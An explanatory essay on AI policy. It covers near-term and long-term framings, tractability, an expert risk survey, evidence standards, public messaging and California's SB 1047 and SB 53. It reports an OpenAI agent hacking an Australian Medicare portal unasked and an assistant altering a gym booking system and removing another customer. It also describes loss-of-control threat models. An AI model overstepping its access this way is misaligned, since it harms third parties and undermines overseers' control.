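# AI policy now and later: choosing measures that address present harms and still matter for advanced AI

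## Present harms, advanced-AI risks, and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, standards and public programmes through which governments try to influence how companies build AI systems and how people use them. For about a decade, people who work on AI policy have disagreed over whether to focus first on the harm AI systems do now or on the harm far more capable systems might do. Each side has its own organisations and preferred laws, and legislators with time for only one AI bill in a session hear from both.

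A present harm is damage that AI systems in use today cause and that someone can document. One example is hiring software that ranks women lower because it learned from the past decisions of managers who passed over women. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) recount how altered audio clips and social media bots helped to amplify ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections.

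An advanced-AI risk is the possibility that misuse, accident or loss of human control of AI more capable than most systems in use will cause very large harm. A person with little training might use a highly capable model to make and release a pathogen. Or a system that runs a company's servers might pursue a goal its developers never intended and work around their attempts to stop it. Neither has happened on a catastrophic scale, so the case for acting rests on argument, experiments and smaller incidents that look like early versions of these harms.

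A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do most paid work. Two people who agree about how bad a disaster would be can still want different laws this year if one has a timeline of four years and the other has a timeline of forty.

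### What each side has asked for

In March 2023 the two programmes appeared within days of each other. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter also called for less drastic measures: new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, and public money for safety research.

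The best-known reply came from four researchers whose earlier paper on the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots", was cited in the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted protection for workers, including those who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs, and a say for the people the systems affect most, such as migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken.

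The two lists overlap more than their tone suggests. Both include ways to identify synthetic media and would hold companies responsible for harm. Gebru and colleagues wrote that they agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, but they rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds" around them. One practical difference is that the letter's most drastic demand applies only to developers of powerful systems, while the duties in the reply apply to anyone who builds or deploys a system, whether it is a modest product or a frontier model.

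The two programmes also have different advocates. Researchers in algorithmic fairness and the social study of technology have done the most to press the case on present harms, often from small institutes such as AI Now in New York or Timnit Gebru's DAIR. Those who have raised concerns about advanced-AI risk include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, some of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of several AI companies, whose involvement makes many critics uncomfortable.

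The quarrel between them is older than the letter. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and a year later Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, called such fears a distraction from problems that AI was already causing. Some writers on the other side held that the danger from superhuman AI dwarfed any present concern, and by 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, was describing a split between "presentists" and "futurists". The pause letter brought the argument to people outside academia. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who replied to it, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced the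 extinction statement, a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On the same day Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, and that the industry leaders among the signatories had proposed rules that would further cement their own power. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that talk of AI doomsday spurs nations to compete and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) disputed the editorial in July in *Nature and the Machines*, and in August Brauner and Chan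 (2023) argued in TIME, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that fear of catastrophe was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

In the release, the Center for AI Safety had itself called it crucial to address the negative effects that people already feel. So hardly anyone in 2023 was denying that present harms exist. People disagreed about which concern should take priority, and about the distraction claim, the idea that attention to one concern reduces attention to the other.

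### Four dimensions under two labels

"Near-term" and "long-term" had by then become the usual names for the two concerns. They sound like positions on a calendar. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the ways in which researchers had defined the two words and found four different things underneath:

- Capabilities: whether to focus on the AI systems that exist or on much more advanced ones.
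- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on problems that are relatively certain and well understood or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to those that could be especially large.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern the timing of different things, while the last two are closer to motives. Ng's remark about Mars is an argument from certainty, that nobody can work productively on a problem so poorly understood. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on advanced AI, gave a reason based on extremity when it wrote that, other things equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply. The four dimensions tend to vary together, since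 anyone looking for the largest possible effects usually has to accept some speculation. But they don't always, and the labels "near-term" and "long-term" can't describe the cases where they differ.

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that even a single source could define "near-term" and "long-term" by different criteria. A 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those society was already grappling with, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. These definitions leave out questions about the distant effects of present systems, such as whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could lead to irreversible inequality, and whether data-hungry applications are changing what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field might be neglecting such questions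 partly because they belonged to neither camp.

The labels also led people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on their coming soon. Etzioni had treated "long-term" as a claim about dates, but in Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could make progress on it yet.

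The underlying disagreement is partly about values and partly about forecasts. Someone who thinks the worst-off have first claim on help will probably work on AI and global inequality whatever the odds of catastrophe. Someone who expects very fast progress over the next few years will find preparing for advanced systems urgent, whether or not they care about the distant future. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces one root of the conflict to disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. It also argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and failures of control could do serious damage within a decade. The labels are also insulting, because "near-term" hints that a person is short-sighted while "long-term"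 flatters whoever uses it.

### Where four cases fall

The dimensions are easier to judge with the four cases below. The first two, the hiring tool and a fraud, are illustrations of familiar types. The third happened in June 2026, and the fourth is a hypothesis about the coming decades.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Ordinary software | Immediate for the applicant, perhaps lasting for the group | High for one rejection, low for lasting inequality | Small per decision, large if many employers use the tool |
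| Deepfake fraud | Current generative tools | Immediate | High | Limited to the victims' losses |
| AI agent breaks into a government data portal | Beyond most systems in public use | Immediate | High; documented | Minor in this instance |
| Slow erosion of human control | Starts with current systems and grows with better ones | Years to decades | Low | As large as any risk under discussion |

The hiring tool may have lasting effects, even though it seems the plainest near-term problem. A rejected applicant misses out on a job this month. If many employers buy the same software, it rejects the same people at each one. They gain less experience, and the next generation of tools is trained on records in which they did worse. This is the kind of lasting effect Prunkl and Whittlestone had in mind. Nobody knows how strong it is, which is why the table gives this case two entries for certainty.

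In the fraud, a criminal clones a finance director's voice, calls a junior accountant and has money sent abroad. The loss is quick, easy to prove and limited to the victim, so of the cases here, this one best fits the near-term label. But thieves aren't the only people who can use the technique. Iluobe and Selvan cite the Kenyan audio clips and attempts, documented by OpenAI, to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They argue that widespread disinformation can undermine democratic accountability, weaken oversight and make it easier for power to concentrate. The path from a faked phone call to that outcome is long and uncertain, but similar tools are used in both.

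The break-in involved an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing sites and running code. OpenAI was running it internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" but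 was concerned that the agent had broken in without being asked to.

By the definitions above, this is a small present harm. It also fits what people worried about loss of control had been describing for years, in which a system gets around a barrier set by humans to finish its task. In an even smaller case, ASD (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, warned in August about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The user had wanted a place in a class and had not approved any of this. Both events show that AI systems already take unintended actions. Neither shows that a more capable system would do the same thing on a larger scale or that its developers could not stop it.

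Humans could lose control to AI gradually, without any single decisive event. Older accounts of catastrophe had AI systems seizing control rapidly, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in a critique of the newer ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a different route, in which companies and governments hand one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until human work and judgement matter little in the economy or the state. This weakens the explicit control people exercise through votes, rules and supervision, and also the control they have because institutions need them to function. For example, a ministry that replaced its ten thousand clerks with software would no longer have to consider what clerks will put up with. The loss can build up from many small changes, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile machine. The weak point of the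 scenario is its assumption that people would either fail to notice or be unable to reverse course, which nobody can yet test directly.

No single line divides the cases in the table consistently. Sorting by how advanced the system is separates the break-in from the hiring tool, the fraud and the early steps of the erosion of control. Sorting by how soon effects arrive puts the break-in with the fraud, and the hiring tool on both sides. Sorting by the size of the possible loss puts the erosion of control in a group of its own, as the largest, although it may begin with software that offices already buy. The case whose mechanism most resembles science fiction has done the least damage.

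What counts as near-term also changes over time. In 2020, an agent that could find a security hole in a government server unaided while finishing a research task would have counted as a long-term concern because of its capability. Six years later, the Australian government was holding an inquiry into one. The classification also depends on when people expect more advanced AI. Someone who expects AI to outperform human experts within three years must count the engineered pathogen as a near-term danger, while someone who expects it in forty years need not, even though both are looking at the same models. A legislator who asks for a bill on "near-term AI issues" therefore hasn't yet specified whether it should cover the Medicare agent.

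### Proximate and structural safety

In studying how African governments weigh AI's promise against its dangers, Iluobe and Selvan tried to draw a more useful distinction between two kinds of danger. Proximate safety concerns near-term and relatively tractable risks from AI systems already in use, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns longer-term and harder risks that may arise as systems become more capable. These include the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. The structural idea comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who in 2019 separated the risks that arise when AI reshapes incentives and power from the risks of accident and misuse. Iluobe and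 Selvan insist that neither of their categories ranks above the other.

Iluobe and Selvan used these terms to code 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They coded each document by hand. All fourteen strategies and frameworks received the top rating for emphasis on development. On safety, six rated low and only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, rated high. When governments wrote about dangers, they focused overwhelmingly on immediate ones: disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Concentrated power and the risks of frontier systems received little attention. The ratings are coarse, and Iluobe and Selvan caution that they measure how governments present AI in public, which may differ considerably from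 what ministries do.

The distinction is useful because it sorts risks by who can act on them. A national regulator can act against faked election audio, with help from the platforms that carry it. No African parliament acting alone can prevent power over frontier models from concentrating in a few foreign companies; that requires international coordination and participation in the forums where others write the rules. For a country that imports most of its AI, knowing who can act is more useful than knowing whether a danger is five or twenty years away. The new terms also cover technological dependence, which the old labels handle badly. Iluobe and Selvan observe that this dependence is building up now, even if its worst effects come later.

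But each term again combines several claims. Proximate risks are by definition near in time, tied to existing systems and relatively tractable, but these three properties may not go together. Bias that a hiring tool has learned from decades of unequal hiring may well be harder to remove than a security flaw in a server. Iluobe and Selvan cite Prunkl and Whittlestone's warning about conflated labels but largely accept the risk, offering their pair of terms as a heuristic.

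The Medicare break-in seems to fit both of Iluobe and Selvan's categories. It seems proximate because an existing system did it, and an Australian agency could close the portal and move the data. It also seems structural because the agent was running inside an American company, beyond the reach of any Australian safety test, and did something its developers had not intended. The engineered pathogen does not clearly fit either category. It is not a harm that systems in use already cause, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had deliberately kept misuse out of the structural category. Iluobe and Selvan's terms work best for the question they were addressing, which was what a government with limited capacity can handle by itself. The terms do not establish which risks are distant or which are large.

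Policymakers can assess any proposed measure without a perfect pair of terms by asking separately which systems it covers, when the harm would arrive, how certain people are of that harm, and how bad it could get. Choosing is harder when the answers favor different measures. A law requiring employers to test hiring software for bias might pass this year but have no bearing on an engineered pathogen, while a ban on training the largest models might be relevant to that threat but never pass. Lazar and colleagues, though impatient with the extinction statement, wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare society to deal with new ones as people learn more about them. Whether such institutions are possible depends on whether a government can choose a measure because it is achievable now and have it still matter if AI becomes far more capable, which can't be determined from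 either camp's label.

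## What makes a policy measure tractable, and which concerns that favours

When legislators call an AI bill tractable, they usually mean that it could pass. Researchers who compare social problems use the word to mean how much of a problem people can expect to solve with an added unit of effort. A bill can be tractable in the first sense but not the second if it would pass easily but solve almost nothing.

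### The formula and a worked example

The usual formula comes from people deciding where to give money or spend a career. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by an organisation that gives career advice, splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

- Scale: good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability: share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
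- Neglectedness: proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The guide calls tractability "solvability" and defines it as the share of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve if they doubled the effort going into it. Multiplying solvability by scale and neglectedness cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a state has $1 million to add to either a programme against voice-cloning fraud or one against engineered pathogens. All the figures here are invented. The fraud costs residents $500 million a year. Each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an engineered pathogen causes a trillion dollars of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

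| | Voice-cloning fraud | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Current spending per year | $20 million | $2 million |
| Share solved if spending doubles | 20% | 2% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 5% | 50% |
| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss avoided | $5 million | $10 million |

The fraud is ten times as tractable, but the money does twice as much good against the pathogen, because that problem is twice as large and gets a tenth of the spending. This result depends heavily on the 2%, which is a guess. At 1% the two programmes tie, and at half a percent the fraud programme is twice as good. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires predicting the future, while the other two mostly require measuring the present.

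*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that tractability varies widely, with a doubling of resources perhaps cutting the damage from an easy problem by 10 to 100 percent and from a slow one by only 1 percent. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for a similar spread, but adds that the formula suits some problems badly. Clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, costs about the same per bag from the first bag to the last. Legislation also fits poorly, because a campaign that wins three quarters of the votes it needs gets no law.

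A simpler method for a single measure is to multiply the chance of enacting it by the share of the problem it would solve once in force. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10 percent reduction. By that rule, a bill with an 80 percent chance of passing that would solve 1 percent of a problem scores 0.8 percent, while a bill with a 5 percent chance that would solve 30 percent scores 1.5 percent. The rule leaves out what a failed attempt uses up, including allies and committee time that could have gone to something else.

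The guide also warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health". In AI policy, people often compare a narrow present harm, such as cloned voices in phone fraud, with a problem as broad as loss of human control. Some of the apparent difference in tractability comes from how narrowly they defined each problem. Advanced-AI risk also includes narrow problems, such as securing one company's models against theft.

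### Where feasibility, measurability and urgency come apart from it

Political feasibility, the chance that a government can enact a measure and keep it in force, is one part of tractability. A resolution condemning deepfake fraud might pass unanimously without recovering any victim's money. A rule requiring banks to hold first-time transfers to unfamiliar accounts for a day might prevent much of the fraud, but opposition from banks might well defeat it.

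Being able to measure a problem is also different from being able to reduce it. Doctors can measure ageing in great detail, and 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of global ill health to it, yet many scientists believe it is very hard to do anything about. Conversely, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that thieves will copy a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, but security engineers know plenty of ways to make copying harder.

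Urgency is how much people lose by waiting. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model next week, the case is urgent because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copies. But a legislature that next meets in two months can do nothing about it. A problem can also become less tractable as the evidence about it improves. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can steer a technology early on but don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily.

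### Why present harms look easier

Present harms have advantages in tractability. When a hiring tool ranks women lower, a rejected applicant can complain, sue or testify at a hearing. The employer has records of who applied and who got an interview, so an investigator can compare the rates before and after a fix. In many countries discrimination law already forbids the result, whatever software produced it, and an agency enforces that law. An extra million dollars would pay for more investigators to do work the agency already knows how to do. If the concern is an engineered pathogen that nobody has made yet, there are no victims to testify and no before-and-after rates to compare. Few governments have an agency with legal power over an AI model that might help someone make one.

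In September 2024, AI bills on known harms did better with California's governor than a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the largest models. Newsom (2024) rejected the latter in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, where he mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous thirty days, all on "specific, known risks".

Even when a harm has known victims and good data, more effort doesn't guarantee progress. Developers find it fairly easy to train a language model not to say hostile things about a demographic group. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that models trained this way still show subtler bias in the words and ideas they associate with different people. Open hostility is easy both to see and to fix, so a regulator who tested only for that would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

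The main objection to choosing measures by tractability is that in practice it selects what people can count. Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the available evidence on AI is lopsided. Researchers study a technology's effects on society less because they can't easily reproduce them in a laboratory. Problems without precedent leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings. AI researchers are also unrepresentative. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender and pays less attention to caste or to religious conflict in India. The bias toward what researchers can measure therefore hides some present harms as well as the risks from advanced AI.

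The formula gives an unlikely success its full expected value. 80,000 Hours offers several rules of thumb for scoring solvability, and only one requires rigorous evidence that an intervention works. Others cover whether anyone could cheaply test an unproven idea, and whether something unlikely to work could make a huge contribution if it did. Problems arise when people fill in the numbers. An official who has to defend an estimate in public will be tempted to enter zero for anything uncertain. An advocate who doesn't have to defend one can make almost any catastrophe look like the top priority by multiplying an enormous loss by a small invented percentage.

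More elaborate scoring doesn't remove the problem. Carvão and colleagues built a tool that rates AI bills on how strongly their text emphasises aims such as safety, civil rights and industrial policy. They say that it does not assess whether a bill would work, and that any framework embeds value choices in what it measures. A computer can extract emphasis from a bill's text, but that doesn't provide the estimate of effect required by the tractability formula.

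### What 272 experts expected mitigation to do

Researchers can estimate risks that have no track record by asking specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 about 24 AI risks, from discrimination and fraud to loss of control. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

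For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, with equivalents for damage to things like democracy and civil rights. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are, with no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

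Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5 percent, and five were still above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The table shows the risks whose estimates fell most, along with power centralisation. The last column is calculated from the published averages, some of which are rounded.

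| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | about 39% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers models that can do things like deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

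If these figures can be read as a ranking by tractability, they are evidence against the view that only present harms are tractable, because the biggest falls are in risks from very capable systems. Inequality and environmental harm, which are already under way, remain among the worst risks even with mitigations. One participant explained that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems".

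But Saeri and colleagues say that their study's design cannot support that reading. They offer three explanations for the larger falls but no way to choose between them. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or they may know of mitigations already in progress. The falls may also be larger because the risks started higher, since a risk that starts at 21 percent can fall further than one that starts at 10 percent. Comparing proportional falls partly corrects for this, and it changes the order, moving competitive dynamics to the top.

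A more basic problem is that the survey did not specify the resources devoted to mitigation. Tractability is the share of a problem solved per increase in resources, so the survey covers only the first half of the ratio. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigation scenario short because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would steer the answers. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One participant may have pictured better testing and another an international treaty. The scenario also stipulates that the efforts are cost-effective, which is part of what a tractability estimate should establish. Saeri and colleagues list as limitations that they did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is.

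The starting percentages also need care. The participants are specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and each rated only the areas they knew, so as few as 34 people rated some of the risks. Domain experts often give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, although for a far worse event, such as 800 million deaths. The Delphi results do show that a broad group of specialists, asked about moderate and affordable measures, did not regard advanced-AI risks as intractable. That is some evidence against dismissing the risks on those grounds, but it gives no reason to prefer one bill over another.

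### How much evidence to wait for

If the numbers are this weak, a government could reasonably wait for better ones. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much risk AI adds to that of existing technology, a taxonomy of possible interventions, and a blueprint matching candidate responses to different conditions in society. The case for requiring strong evidence first is that a ban or licensing scheme based on a mistaken forecast can do lasting damage, and governments find it hard to withdraw rules once companies and agencies have organised themselves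 around them.

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a high bar for action can prevent people from ever gathering it. They also think the four milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. Much of their argument depends on distinguishing two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They grant that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the understanding.

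They list fifteen such process measures, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. They counted nine of the fifteen as fully in place in the European Union at the time, and one in the United States, a government AI institute.

Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may later read a memo about them to a jury. Without a duty to document risks, a company that looks hard for them is creating evidence against itself. A government that waits for companies to volunteer proof of risk could wait a very long time.

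Casper and colleagues also question motives. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation, and five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers deserved to know this, but a conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument and doesn't show that it is wrong.

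Demands for evidence can defeat measures against both present and future harms, whether the proposed rule concerns biased hiring software or pathogens. Casper and colleagues quote the veto of the California bill, which was aimed at a speculative catastrophe. They also quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called action on it a solution in search of a problem.

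Whether a measure regulates substance or process only partly determines how tractable it is. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registration practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Outside audits and staged releases are more burdensome, and to defend these they point out that the largest developers have already promised to do similar things. Process regulation also does not help with a danger whose first clear evidence would be the disaster itself, so someone eventually has to set a substantive limit with incomplete information.

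Even so, the two sides were closer than their titles suggest. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out that advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify", and one of its top recommendations was that third parties audit companies' safety plans and practices, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Casper and colleagues' list also includes independent assessment.

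### What moves the public

Better evidence about a risk is not enough to win the votes for a law. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

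Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did poorly, though a single unpopular message accounted for much of the mental health result. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Even among 18-to-24-year-olds, it ranked only fourth of six.

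In several of the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues collected, around 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57 percent who worried about jobs in a survey of five countries in June 2025. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans found 71 percent concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. If concern were all that mattered, loss of control would be a good campaign issue.

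The results are compatible because poll respondents can say that something worries them without weighing it against other concerns, whereas people in the message test had to choose among worries. In the June 2025 survey, respondents also ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians respond to what voters rank highly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue ranks low, elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome, and industry lobbies are well placed among them. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's older version of this point, that firms with a lot at stake in a rule will work harder to shape it than a public whose members each have little at stake.

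The test only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest theme might still persuade plenty of people, and choosing a message on a screen is very different from calling a representative. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but seldom connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, regard extinction as a real danger and want to use everyday concerns to build demand for laws that reduce AI risk in general. That strategy depends on people who mobilise over chatbots and children going on to support rules on frontier models. The message test did not examine whether they will, or whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms, which other researchers have studied with survey experiments.

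### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is an unusually clear example of what a measure may have to give up to be politically feasible, because the same senator tried twice to pass an AI safety bill. Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener made concessions, including removing a proposed Frontier Model Division after complaints about institutional overhead, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. San Francisco Public Press still counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their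 opposition.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while the bill would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of large models. He thought it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted any California rule to rest on empirical evidence.

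The first of these objections cannot have been decisive, because SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, also defines its scope by size. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It differs from the vetoed bill in how much it requires of them. The table compares four provisions across the vetoed bill, the version of SB 53 before the legislature in the summer of 2025, and the final law. It draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and on analyses by the legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

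| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Disclosure only | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

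Wiener's California State Senate press release stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. More concessions came in the last weeks of the session. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen changes and states that their purpose was to address opposition. The changes removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead. Several kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they had caused harm, so a company has to report the theft of its model weights only if someone is hurt or killed as a result.

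Some late changes weakened the bill, but at least one strengthened it. The death toll that defines a catastrophic risk fell from 100 people to 50 after a committee chair questioned the higher figure. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had wanted each edit and why, but a spokesperson said staff were unable to answer. The Assembly then passed the bill by 57 votes to 7.

The remaining law covered disclosure, incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared it with a set of safety principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It noted that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles, but the political process had rejected the provisions that made the difference. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*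 said that without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. It also said that published safety plans could have an indirect benefit by later helping courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

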